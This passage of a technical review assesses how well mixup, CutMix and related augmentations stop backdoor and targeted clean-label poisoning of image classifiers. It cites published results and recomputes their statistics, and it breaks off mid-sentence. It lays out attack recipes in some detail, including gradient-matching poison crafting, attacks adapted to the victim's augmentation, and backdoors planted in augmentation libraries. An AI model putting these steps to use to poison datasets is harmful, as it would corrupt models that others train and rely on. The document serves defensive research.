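| Faint random noise over the whole image | 99.97% | 99.11% | 15.30% |
| Faint stripes over the whole image | 99.91% | 52.11% | 99.95% |
| Faint reflection of another scene | 95.16% | 8.76% | 91.86% |

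The stripes and reflections survived cutout almost completely, as expected. The random noise did not, but cutout can hardly explain that, because the noise covered all 1,024 pixels and cutout's 3×3 square hid only 9 of them. The further training on clean images was probably the main cause, so it is difficult to judge how much cutout contributed to any of these results.

Mixup did best against reflections, which look rather like mixup images because a second picture shows faintly through the first. Training with mixup teaches the network not to decide the label from a faint overlay alone. *Neural Attention Distillation* concludes from the comparison that augmentation weakens a backdoor only when the augmented images resemble the trigger. This fits the reflection result and cutout's result on the checkerboard, since a small black square looks somewhat like a small patch, but it doesn't fit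 cutout's result on random noise. Mixup also reduced average clean accuracy more than cutout did, from 83.50% to 77.92%, compared with 81.46% for cutout.

The more recent *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* tests CutMix as a baseline on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small squares. The attacker poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 and changed the labels. The victim then tried to repair the backdoored model by training it with CutMix for 30 epochs, or passes through the data.

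| Trigger | Before repair | After CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 96.3% | 87.1% |
| Geometric warp (WaNet) | 84.7% | 70.6% |
| Transformation such as a rotation (BATT) | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Object in the scene (PhysicalBA) | 89.4% | 64.9% |

These results are poor for every trigger, including the patch. They differ sharply from the 7.0% that Borgnia and colleagues measured, but the experiments also differ in the network, the number of poisons, the labels and, probably most importantly, the timing. CutMix can keep a network from learning to depend on a patch, but it may do little to weaken a strong response that the network has already learned. Since the patch survived too, the results for WaNet and BATT provide little evidence about whether covering the whole image protects a trigger.

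The same experiment included ShrinkPad, which shrinks each image and pads the border before the model classifies it. This cut the patch's success rate from 96.3% to 14.4%, far lower than with CutMix, presumably because the patch no longer had the size or position the model had learned. ShrinkPad did much less against the warp, which still succeeded 51.3% of the time, and nothing against BATT, which succeeded 99.9% of the time. Simple image changes can therefore disable some backdoors without retraining, but the result again depends heavily on the trigger.

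No published work appears to test mixup or CutMix, used from the start of training, against a faint blend, a sinusoidal pattern, a warp or a sample-specific trigger. For the first three, the only results come from the repair experiments above. For sample-specific triggers, there seems to be no repair test of mixup or CutMix on its own either. This gap is serious because the strong results for CutMix all come from patch attacks, and an attacker can use another kind of trigger.

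### Mixup as part of a repair method

In *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) introduced Neural mask Fine-Tuning (NFT), a repair method based on mixup, and tested it on many more triggers. They assume the defender has a backdoored model and a small set of trusted clean images, but doesn't know the trigger.

If the defender did know the trigger $\delta$, repair would be easy. They could add it to clean images $x_i$, keep the correct labels $y_i$, and train the model $f_\theta$ to minimize

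$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{ideal}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i,\,f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big).$$

The model would learn to treat the trigger as another harmless change to the image. Other repair methods try to reconstruct $\delta$ through a compute-intensive search. Karim and colleagues instead train on mixup blends of the clean images. They prove that, for a two-class ReLU network and a small enough trigger, the mixup loss is at least as large as an approximation of the ideal loss. A low mixup loss then implies a low ideal loss, so the defender can weaken the backdoor without finding the trigger.

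The condition is that the length of $\delta$, taken as a list of pixel changes, is at most

$$\varepsilon=\min_i\; R_i\,c_x\,\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]\,\sqrt{d},$$

where $R_i$ is the cosine of the angle between an image and the network's gradient at that image, $d$ is the number of pixel values, and $c_x\sqrt{d}$ is a lower limit on the length of the images. Many triggers probably violate it. A 3×3 patch that changes each of its color values by half the brightness range has about 9% of the length of a uniformly mid-gray 32×32 image. The similar bound for attacks on finished models covered only about 2% in the small network that Zhang and colleagues studied. So the theorem offers a reason why mixup might help, but probably doesn't cover the attacks in the experiments.

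NFT also restricts what the repair can change. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and with few clean images the model soon overfits and loses accuracy. NFT leaves the weights $\theta$ alone and gives each neuron a mask, a single number that multiplies all its incoming weights. The masks start at 1, and training can only lower them, to a limit that is looser in deeper layers. The full objective is

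$$\min_{M}\;\mathcal{L}^{\text{mix}}(\theta\odot M)+\eta\,\lVert M_0-M\rVert_1,$$

where $M$ contains the masks, $M_0$ their starting values, and $\eta$ sets the penalty for moving away from them. The penalty matters most when there are very few clean images. In effect, NFT turns down the neurons that respond to the trigger while disturbing the rest of the network as little as possible.

Karim and colleagues tested NFT on 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training set poisoned and clean images equal to 1% of the training set available for the repair. It worked against all the main types of trigger:

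| Trigger | Success before | Success after NFT | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100% | 1.74% | 92.96% | 90.82% |
| Faint blend | 100% | 0.31% | 94.11% | 93.17% |
| Sinusoidal pattern | 100% | 0.12% | 88.64% | 87.16% |
| Geometric warp (WaNet) | 98.64% | 2.38% | 92.29% | 89.65% |
| Sample-specific (ISSBA) | 99.80% | 4.24% | 92.78% | 90.18% |

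Across all 14 attacks, attack success fell by an average of 95.56 percentage points and clean accuracy by 1.81. The worst result was for a composite backdoor, which still succeeded 21.60% of the time. On ImageNet, attack success fell by an average of 94.03 points and clean accuracy by 2.84. The repair took 28.4 seconds on average, compared with 92.5 to 118.1 seconds for five competing methods.

Low attack success doesn't always mean that the model classifies triggered images correctly again. After the repair, the model almost never assigned images with the sinusoidal trigger to the target class, but it labeled only 55.18% of them correctly, compared with 86.82% of images with the patch trigger. An attacker who only wanted to cause mistakes would still have had some success with the sinusoidal trigger.

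Mixup contributed less to NFT's results than the theory suggests. When Karim and colleagues removed it in tests with 10 and 100 clean images, attack success was only about six percentage points higher, and clean accuracy improved. Most of the drop in attack success from nearly 100% therefore came from adjusting the masks on clean images, so NFT is weak evidence that mixup alone could stop blended, warping or sample-specific triggers.

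### What replaced mixup repair

Newer defenses mostly try to identify the poisoned images instead of weakening their effect through augmentation, partly because repair with clean images has proved unreliable. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested four older repair methods, not including NFT, against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10. Each method was given a clean set equal to 5% of the training data. Average attack success after repair ranged from 11.9% to 55.0% across the methods.

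Their own defense needs CLIP, a public model trained on images and captions, but no trusted images. It flags images whose labels are unlikely according to CLIP, often a sign that an attacker changed the labels, and images that the suspect model learned unusually easily, often a sign of a trigger. It then trains the model further to keep what it learned from the apparently clean images and unlearn the suspicious ones. Average attack success fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, and clean accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.2%. The method depends on CLIP having some ability at the task or on the trigger being unusually easy to learn. On a dataset of house numbers, where CLIP's accuracy was only 13.4%, one of three attacks still succeeded every time.

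Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, train a reference model to have as strong a backdoor as possible, use it to pick out the poisoned images, and train a new model on the rest. This method doesn't need an outside model. In their tests, which included patches, a faint blend and a warp, the highest attack success rate was below 2%.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a separate branch to the network to absorb the poisoned examples early in training. Even when an attacker optimized the triggers to keep that branch from learning them, the attack succeeded 0.01% of the time and clean accuracy was 94.16%.

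## Do they stop targeted clean-label poisons?

Data augmentation and input mixing sometimes stop targeted clean-label poisons. In tests from 2020 and 2021, mixup and CutMix nearly eliminated Poison Frogs, an early attack on fine-tuned models, but did much less against its successor, Convex Polytope. Witches' Brew is the strongest of the three attacks against models trained from scratch. Two-way mixup halved its success rate and CutMix made little difference, while four-way mixup and MaxUp stopped almost every attempt. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the defense, and attackers who prepare for it regain much of their lost success rate. The tests were small, with 10 or 20 runs each, so chance could explain several of the differences between methods.

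### Poison Frogs: copying the target's features

Suppose an attacker wants a model to label one particular photograph of a fish, the target $t$, as a dog. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, start from an ordinary photograph of a dog, the base $b$, and compute a poison

$$p = \arg\min_{x}\; \|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2,$$

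where $f(x)$ is the list of features that the network computes just before its final layer. The first term brings the poison's features close to the target's, and the second keeps its pixels close to the base. The algorithm alternates between the two, taking a step toward the target's features and then pulling the pixels back toward the dog. This method is called feature collision.

A person would label the poison "dog", but its features lie among those of the fish. When the victim trains a new final layer, the class boundary has to tilt to put the poison on the dog side, and the target, which has almost the same features, usually ends up there too.

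In their main experiment, Shafahi and colleagues used only one poison per target. They froze a public network and fitted a new final layer to 1,801 images of dogs and fish, including the poison. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets. The decision boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, yet test accuracy fell by only 0.2%. However, the setup favored the attacker, because the final layer had 2,048 weights, more than the number of training images, and could therefore fit even a very odd example.

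The attack is much harder when the victim retrains the whole network. The earlier layers can then change so that the poison's features move back among those of its own class, leaving the target where it was. Shafahi and colleagues found that the boundary then barely moved. They had to use about 50 poisons and blend a faint copy of the target into each, and even then the success rate reached only 60%.

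### Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope: surrounding the target

A poison that matches the target's features in the attacker's network may not match them in the victim's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, relaxed this requirement. Their attack, Convex Polytope, places several poisons around the target in feature space, so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs:

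$$\phi(x_t)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\,\phi(x_p^{(j)}), \qquad c_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j=1.$$

Here $\phi$ is the feature extractor, $x_t$ the target and $x_p^{(j)}$ the $j$-th poison. A linear final layer gives each image a score $w^\top\phi(x)+a$, which is positive if the image belongs to the poisons' class. The target's score is then

$$w^\top\phi(x_t)+a=\sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\big(w^\top\phi(x_p^{(j)})+a\big).$$

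If every poison has a positive score, the target must have one too. Any final layer that fits the poisons therefore misclassifies the target, whatever the rest of the training data is. Zhu and colleagues also prove that only a target inside this region is certain to be misclassified.

The attacker adjusts the poisons, typically five, to bring the target as close as possible to such an average in several surrogate networks at once. No single poison has to resemble the target, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that feature collision could leave a visible fish tail in photographs of hooks meant to attack a picture of a fish. Convex Polytope succeeded more than half the time on networks the attacker had not seen, with 1% of the training set poisoned.

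Convex Polytope's weakness is that its optimization can stop once the target is barely inside the region, so the target may fall outside in a slightly different network. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) fixed this by setting every weight $c_j$ to $1/k$, which puts the target at the center and removes the slowest part of the computation. Convex Polytope needed about 17 GPU-hours to make five poisons with 18 surrogate networks, and about 15 of those hours went to finding the weights. Bullseye Polytope was about 12 times faster and improved average attack success by 26.75% when the victim fine-tuned the whole network.

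Neither feature collision nor the Bullseye objective works well on a typical network trained from scratch, which has no fixed feature space. On a ResNet-18, Geiping and colleagues measured success rates of 1.25% for feature collision and 3.75% for the Bullseye objective, compared with 90% for their own attack, Witches' Brew. But on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44% of the time against a different network trained from scratch, while Witches' Brew succeeded 32% of the time.

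### Witches' Brew: matching gradients

Witches' Brew is the gradient-matching attack, which alters images so that training on them pushes the network's parameters in the same direction as training on the mislabeled target would. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Train or download a clean surrogate network and freeze its parameters.
2. Pick some training images from the class that the target should end up in. On CIFAR-10 this usually means 500 images, or 1% of the training set.
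3. Give each image a random perturbation within the budget.
4. Randomly shift and flip the images, compute their combined gradient, and adjust the perturbations so that it points more nearly in the target's direction. Clip any change that exceeds the budget.
5. Repeat step 4 for 250 rounds, then start again from new random perturbations. After eight such attempts, keep the set with the closest match.

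The attacker matches gradients for only one set of parameters, but the victim's parameters change during training. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the two gradients stay within 90 degrees of each other, with some margin, and the victim takes small enough steps, training on the poisons also keeps lowering the attacker's loss. The proof doesn't show that the gradients stay aligned, but in an experiment the alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, whereas it turned negative on clean data.

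The attack also takes little compute. Poisoning ImageNet took less than four GPU-hours with a public network as the surrogate. A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned data gave the target the attacker's label 80% of the time, with only 0.05% of the images altered, each by at most 8/255. Geiping and colleagues also tested one poisoned dataset, with changes of up to 32/255, on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose models they couldn't inspect. The attacker's label was the top prediction in one of five runs and among the top five predictions in all of them.

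### Results against an unprepared attacker

The table gives the results from *DP-InstaHide*, in which Borgnia and colleagues tested all three attacks. The success counts were calculated from the published percentages. The 95% Wilson intervals, which suit small samples, were calculated from those counts and do not appear in the paper.

| Attack | Training | Successes | Poison success | 95% interval |
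|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | No mixing | 16 of 20 | 80% | 58–92% |
| Poison Frogs | Mixup | 1 of 20 | 5% | 1–24% |
| Poison Frogs | CutMix | 1 of 20 | 5% | 1–24% |
| Convex Polytope | No mixing | 19 of 20 | 95% | 76–99% |
| Convex Polytope | Mixup | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48–85% |
| Convex Polytope | CutMix | 10 of 20 | 50% | 30–70% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | No mixing | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70–97% |
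| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | CutMix | 15 of 20 | 75% | 53–89% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | Cutout | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39–78% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | Two-way mixup | 9 of 20 | 45% | 26–66% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | Four-way mixup | 1 of 20 | 5% | 1–24% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | MaxUp with cutout | 1 of 19 | 5% | 1–25% |
| Witches' Brew, ImageNet | No mixing | 9 of 10 | 90% | 60–98% |
| Witches' Brew, ImageNet | Two-way mixup | 5 of 10 | 50% | 24–76% |
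| Witches' Brew, ImageNet | Four-way mixup | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |

For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, the attacker poisoned 1% of the training set with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and the victim trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. Every victim used ordinary flips and crops, which the attacker had planned for. The paper says all results are averages of 20 trials, but the published MaxUp rate is 5.26%, or one in 19, so one run seems to be missing. For ImageNet, the paper says 0.01% of images were poisoned, "as in the original work". The original experiments used 0.05% or more, so the 0.01% may be a misprint.

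Borgnia and colleagues had already published the same CIFAR-10 results for Witches' Brew in 2020, so the two papers count as one experiment. Because the blending weights are random in the first paper and equal in the second, it is unclear which version of mixup produced the 45% and the 5%.

The Poison Frogs and Convex Polytope results have a similar problem. *DP-InstaHide* reports using the constraints of Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, where the two attacks succeeded only 22% and 33% of the time even when the attacker knew the victim's feature extractor. But its undefended success rates are 80% and 95%, much closer to the 92% and 88% that Schwarzschild and colleagues measured in the attacks' original set-ups, which had looser budgets and no flips or crops. If *DP-InstaHide* used those set-ups, mixing was not especially effective against Convex Polytope, since flips and crops alone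 had cut that attack's success to 19%.

Convex Polytope's design helps explain its resistance. Any final layer that fits all the poisons misclassifies the target, so mixing helps only if it keeps the layer from fitting some of them or shifts their features enough to leave the target outside their convex hull. Poison Frogs has no such guarantee. Borgnia and colleagues point out that it computes each poison independently, which makes the poisons easy to disturb.

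Attacks on fine-tuned models may also have more poisons than they need. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) identifies the smallest group of poisons that could make an attack succeed without the others. This group was about 8% of the 500 poisons, or 40 images, for Witches' Brew with training from scratch, and around 90% for Bullseye Polytope with a frozen feature extractor. The paper's explanation is that a small perturbation can match the features a final layer uses much more easily than it can match the gradient of an entire network. A defense that disrupts a few dozen images might therefore stop Witches' Brew but leave hundreds of working poisons in the other attack.

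### Which differences are larger than chance?

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the defense had no effect. That probability is below 0.01% for the drops against Poison Frogs and for those from four-way mixup and MaxUp against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, so these drops are far too large to be chance. The evidence is also convincing for CutMix against Convex Polytope, at 0.3%, and fairly convincing for two-way mixup against Witches' Brew, at 0.6%.

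The other results are weaker. The probability is 6% for cutout against Witches' Brew, 9% for mixup against Convex Polytope and 41% for CutMix against Witches' Brew, so CutMix might not protect against that attack at all. On ImageNet, the probability is 2% for four-way mixup and 14% for two-way mixup. Because there are eleven comparisons between defended and undefended results, a cautious reader would want probabilities below about 0.5%. That threshold would exclude both ImageNet results and, narrowly, two-way mixup on CIFAR-10.

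Some differences between the defenses are statistically significant. On CIFAR-10, four-way mixup did better against Witches' Brew than two-way mixup, a difference that chance alone would produce 0.8% of the time. MaxUp with cutout did better than cutout alone, where the figure is 0.04%. The difference between two-way mixup and CutMix (45% against 75%) is not significant, since chance would produce one that large about 10% of the time. Around 40 runs per method would probably have been enough to tell whether that difference is real. Schwarzschild and colleagues had already recommended 100 runs per test in 2020, which would narrow the interval around 45% to 36–55%.

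These intervals account for the random choice of targets, but not for differences in network, budget or length of training. The attacks still succeeded 70% or 75% of the time, so *Survey* (2021), a review of image-mixing methods, goes much too far in calling backdoor and targeted attacks "ineffective" against models trained with CutMix and mixup.

### Why CutMix loses its advantage

CutMix did much better than mixup against small patches, but worse against Witches' Brew in the published numbers. Twenty runs are too few to establish that the order reversed, but they make it very unlikely that CutMix kept its large lead.

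The main reason is probably that the perturbation in Witches' Brew covers the whole image. CutMix's pasted box leaves the perturbation outside it at full strength, whereas mixup weakens it everywhere. Witches' Brew also has no trigger for CutMix to separate from its label. The smoother class boundaries that Borgnia and colleagues credited to mixup may help too, but the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

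*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) presents a defense that creates poisons during training and teaches the network to resist them, and shows that several augmentations are special cases of this defense. Mixup amounts to training against an attacker who overlays a faint copy of the target on other images. Cutout amounts to training against gray patches, and CutMix against patches cut from other photographs. On this view, each augmentation should work best against attacks that resemble the one it simulates.

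Their experiments with 4×4 patch backdoors on 5% of CIFAR-10 support this. CutMix reduced the success rate of a noisy checkerboard patch from 70% to 26%, and that of a small Firefox logo from 80% to 26%. Training with patches of random noise reduced the checkerboard's success rate about as much, to 30%, but the logo's only to 66%.

MaxUp with cutout doesn't fit this pattern. It blacks out squares, which look nothing like a faint perturbation, yet it stopped nearly every Witches' Brew attack. Hiding the poison can't explain this, and the attack still succeeded 60% of the time against ordinary cutout. The gradient penalty that Borgnia and colleagues suggested is a better explanation. But MaxUp also changes training much more than cutout does, and that alone could disrupt an attack that wasn't designed for it. In their 2021 paper, Geiping and colleagues note that most changes to the training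 procedure would have this effect, including different learning rates or optimizer settings.

### Budget and length of training

Yang and colleagues later repeated the undefended Witches' Brew attack on many more datasets, but did not test mixup or CutMix. The attack succeeded on 90% of 20 poisoned datasets with a budget of 16/255, matching the undefended rate in *DP-InstaHide*, but on only 25% of 100 datasets with a budget of 8/255. Two-way mixup with equal weights also halves the perturbation, so dilution alone could explain the drop to 45%, even though each poison appears in twice as many blends.

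The 25% success rate came from training for 40 epochs. When Yang and colleagues trained on the same 100 datasets for 200 epochs, a more standard length, the rate rose to 45%. Borgnia and colleagues also trained for only 40 epochs in their CIFAR-10 tests of Witches' Brew, so the rates they measured with mixup and CutMix may understate how often the attack succeeds after training of the usual length.

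## What if the attacker prepares for the augmentation?

An attacker who expects mixup or CutMix can account for it when computing the poisons. In published tests, this preparation restored much of an attack's success against four-way mixup, while MaxUp with cutout withstood it best. The preparation in those tests was basic, so a more thorough attacker could probably do better. Other attackers tamper with the augmentation code or with the software that generates extra training images.

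### Poisons that work on average

Augmentation is random, so an attacker can't know which version of a poisoned image the victim will train on. But mixup and CutMix are public methods with well-known settings, and the attacker can draw random versions too. The aim is then a perturbation that works well on average over those versions. For gradient matching, which makes the poisons' gradient point the same way as that of the mislabeled target, the attacker would minimize

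$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\,1-\cos\Big(g_{\text{target}}(\theta),\;\sum_i \nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}\big(t(x_i+\Delta_i,\,y_i);\,\theta\big)\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters of a surrogate model, and $t$ is a random transformation from the victim's recipe. The transformation may change the label as well as the image. The attacker can't compute these averages exactly, so at each step they draw a few new samples and adjust the perturbations $\Delta_i$ slightly.

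The simplest preparation is to train the surrogate with the victim's augmentation and change nothing else. The surrogate then resembles the victim's model more closely, but the attacker still computes the poisons on unmixed images, so $t$ does not appear in the formula. A more thorough attacker also applies the augmentation while computing the poisons and differentiates through it to find how each pixel of the perturbation affects the loss on the transformed image. The most thorough attacker averages over many surrogates and many transformations.

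Differentiating through input mixing is easy. In the mixup blend $\lambda(x+\Delta)+(1-\lambda)x'$, changing a pixel of $\Delta$ changes the same pixel of the blend by $\lambda$ times as much. In CutMix, the factor is 1 where the poisoned image is visible and 0 where the other image covers it. MaxUp is harder because the victim trains only on the copy with the highest loss. That copy depends on the victim's current parameters, so the attacker has to use a surrogate model to guess which one it will be.

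### Witches' Brew against mixing, with preparation

In 2020, Borgnia and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 tests of Witches' Brew, but had the attacker train the surrogate with the victim's augmentation. They changed nothing else about the attack. The table gives the results as they appear in *DP-InstaHide*, except for the row without mixing, which appears only in the 2020 paper. The last column is not from either paper. It gives the smallest count that produces each percentage with 20 runs, or with any number of runs if 20 can't produce it.

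| Training | Unprepared attacker | Prepared attacker | Count that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 90% | 90% | 18 of 20 |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 13 of 16 |
| Two-way mixup | 45% | 72.73% | 8 of 11 |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 12 of 20 |
| Four-way mixup | 5% | 55% | 11 of 20 |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5.26% | 20% | 4 of 20 |

Both papers report every result as an average of 20 runs, but 20 runs can only produce multiples of 5%. The numbers for cutout and two-way mixup must come from a different number of runs, perhaps because some runs failed or never finished. The 2020 paper reports 72.00% for two-way mixup, which also doesn't fit 20 runs and may be 72.73% with the decimals dropped.

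Preparation clearly helped the attacker against four-way mixup, raising successes from 1 in 20 to 11 in 20. By Fisher's exact test, a rise that large would happen by chance only about 0.1% of the time. The other changes are small enough to be chance, with probabilities between 26% and 50% if the counts in the table are right. MaxUp still gave strong protection, with 4 successes in 20 compared with 18 in 20 without mixing. Four-way mixup probably still helped a little, but the evidence is much weaker, with a 3% probability of a difference that large arising by chance.

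Against four-way mixup, the prepared attack succeeded eleven times as often, even though the attacker did nothing to stop the victim's blending from shrinking each perturbation. Most of four-way mixup's apparent protection therefore seems to have come from the mismatch between a surrogate trained normally and a victim trained with mixup. An attacker can remove that mismatch by training one more model.

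No published test of mixup or CutMix appears to use an attack that combines a matched surrogate, differentiation through the mixing, and averaging over many surrogates. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as what an attacker can achieve with little effort.

### Why CutMix is harder to plan for

The prepared attacker did worse only against CutMix, 60% instead of 75%. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that mixup always leaves the whole perturbation in the image, whereas an attacker can't know in advance where CutMix will place its box. This is a good reason to expect preparation to help less against CutMix, but it doesn't explain why preparation would hurt, so the drop is probably due to chance.

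Equal-weight two-way mixup always halves the strength of every pixel in the perturbation, so the attacker can optimize for half strength from the start, even without knowing the other image in the blend. With CutMix, a different part of the perturbation is missing each time. If the center of a 16×16 box is chosen uniformly at random in a 32×32 image, the box covers a pixel in the middle 25% of the time and a pixel in the corner about 6% of the time. The attacker can calculate these probabilities but can't predict which pixels will be missing together. A perturbation that depends on the combined effect of distant pixels may fail when the box hides some of them.

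The attacker would make the perturbation redundant, so that any large piece of it is enough. This uses up some of the limited perturbation budget. Random crops pose a milder version of the same problem, and Witches' Brew largely overcomes it by averaging over crops. The usual CIFAR-10 crop keeps at least 77% of the image. CutMix removes more on average, and its box can fall in the middle of the image, so it should be harder to overcome. The 2020 test didn't measure how much harder, because the attacker never computed poisons on cut images.

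### A stronger attack on noisy training

In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia and colleagues also added random noise to the training images and tested this against an "improved adaptive attack". They drew the noise from a Laplace distribution, which occasionally produces large values, at scales from 2/255 to 32/255. MaxUp combined with noise at a scale of 16/255 stopped the attack completely. At this scale, the noise changes each pixel by 16/255 on average, which is the most the attacker could change any pixel.

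This is the best published result against a prepared attacker, but it is hard to know how strong the evidence is because the paper doesn't describe how its attack improved on the earlier one. An attacker who averages over noise has an advantage because the noise changes each time the victim trains on an image and tends to cancel out over a long training run, while the perturbation stays the same. If the improved attack didn't average over noise, a better one might defeat the defense.

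### How poison makers came to plan for augmentation

Attackers had started to prepare for variation in training before anyone proposed mixing as a defense. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) wanted poisons that would work on networks trained from scratch, even though the attacker doesn't know the victim's starting parameters or the order of the training images. They found that poisons computed on a single surrogate network fit that network too closely and failed on new ones.

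MetaPoison simulates a short stretch of the victim's training. Starting from a surrogate's parameters $\theta_0$, it takes two training steps on data that include the poisons $X_p$ and then checks the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ on the target with the attacker's label:

$$\theta_{1}=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(X_p;\theta_0),\qquad \theta_{2}=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(X_p;\theta_1),$$

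$$X_p \leftarrow X_p-\beta\,\nabla_{X_p}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes, and the training loss also covers the clean images, which the notation leaves out. The attacker averages the last gradient over 24 surrogates, each at a different stage of training. After every update to the poisons, each surrogate trains for one more epoch, and any surrogate that reaches the last epoch restarts from new random parameters. The poisons therefore have to work both early and late in training and for many different initial parameters.

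With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Changes to the images stayed within 8/255 plus a slight shift in color. Computing 500 poisons took about six GPU-hours.

Huang and colleagues computed their poisons without augmentation. When they then trained victim models with random crops and flips, they were surprised that the success rate dropped only somewhat. Averaging over many surrogate models had apparently made the poisons robust to augmentation that the attacker had not simulated.

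The compute MetaPoison needs rises steeply with the size of the dataset. Geiping and colleagues calculated that poisoning ImageNet with it would take more than 500 GPU-days. Witches' Brew usually uses a single surrogate and instead includes the random shifts and flips. A shift by a fraction of a pixel makes each new pixel a weighted average of up to four old ones, so the attacker can trace the effect on the loss back to the original pixels.

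An ablation, a test that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, supports this choice. Against a victim who used crops and flips, the attack succeeded 91.25% of the time with this step and a single surrogate, and 78.75% of the time with eight surrogates and without the step. The published table lists the 78.75% result under a victim who did not augment. This is probably a misprint, because the caption presents the step as a replacement for the eight surrogates, and a single surrogate already succeeded every time against a victim who did not augment. If it is a misprint, averaging over surrogates gives much of the same resistance to augmentation but takes several times as much computation.

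Using more surrogates helps the attacker most when they don't know the victim's network. In tests on 100 targets with a budget of 8/255, poisons made with one ResNet-18 surrogate succeeded 45% of the time on another ResNet-18 but only 8% of the time on VGG11, an older design. With six surrogates, two from each of three designs, the rates rose to 49% and 35%.

### Sleeper Agent

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl et al., 2021) turned gradient matching into a backdoor attack. The trigger, an 8×8 colored patch, never appears in the training data. The attacker adds the patch to many images from a source class, labels them as a different target class, and computes their average gradient. The attacker then slightly perturbs training images of the target class so that their combined gradient matches this average. A network trained on these poisons tends to classify new patched images from the source class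 as the target class.

By this time, attackers routinely planned for flips and crops. Souri and colleagues took the augmentation step from Witches' Brew and never tested their attack without it. Their ablation covers the two steps they added. The attacker picks the training images with the largest gradients to carry the perturbations, and retrains the surrogate on the partly finished poisons at four points during crafting. Retraining matters because a surrogate trained only on clean data doesn't reflect how a network changes once it has learned from the poisons.

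| Attack on CIFAR-10, 1% poisoned, 16/255 | Success |
|---|---|
| Gradient matching, patch placed at random | 33.95% |
| With retraining | 59.42% |
| With choice of images | 63.49% |
| With both | 85.27% |
| With both and four surrogates | 88.45% |

Increasing the retraining rounds from four to eight gained the attacker only about one percentage point. The attack is weaker when the attacker doesn't know the design of the victim's network. Poisons made with a single ResNet-18 succeeded about 30% of the time on two other designs, and poisons made with ensembles that left out the victim's design had an average success rate of 53.6%.

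Souri and colleagues also trained victims with mixup. The attack still succeeded 69.75% of the time, compared with 85.27% without mixup, even though the attacker hadn't prepared for it. With standard errors of about 11 and 6 percentage points, this difference could easily be due to chance. In *DP-InstaHide*, mixup worked well against the older hidden-trigger backdoor, but that result evidently doesn't carry over to this stronger attack. CutMix might have done better, but Souri and colleagues don't include it.

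No paper introducing a new poisoning attack on classifiers in 2025 or 2026 appears to report a test against mixup or CutMix. Almost all the evidence on prepared attackers therefore comes from experiments in 2020 and 2021.

### Malicious augmentation code

Most people who train image models download a library to do their augmentation. Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentation Backdoors*, showed that whoever writes such a library could plant a backdoor even if the dataset is clean. The malicious code needs access only to the training images and labels that pass through it, not to the victim's model.

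The simplest version uses an ordinary transformation as the trigger. The code occasionally rotates an image by 45 degrees and changes its label to the target class. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way assigned every rotated test image to the target class, and its accuracy on normal images was 94.66%, compared with 94.43% for a clean model. Because the changed labels could reveal the attack, Rance and colleagues also used CutMix as the trigger. Genuine CutMix changes labels too, so the malicious changes are harder to spot. This backdoor worked more than 99% of the time on CIFAR-10, with almost no loss of accuracy.

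They argue that a trainer who applies further augmentation is unlikely to remove such a backdoor, because a later transformation doesn't undo the earlier one. They didn't test this, but it fits CutMix's failure to repair the rotation-based backdoor BATT.

Another version hides the backdoor in a neural network that generates new training images. Inspecting the code would not reveal it, because the malicious behavior is in the network's weights. But the victim would probably notice the loss of accuracy. On handwritten digits, the best result was a 99.65% attack success rate, with accuracy on clean images falling from 99.25% to 83.30%.

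The most subtle version needs neither false labels nor a visible trigger in the training images. It uses AugMix, an augmentation that blends an image with several altered copies of itself in random proportions. The malicious code doesn't choose these proportions at random. It trains its own surrogate alongside the victim's model and looks for the proportions $w$ that minimize

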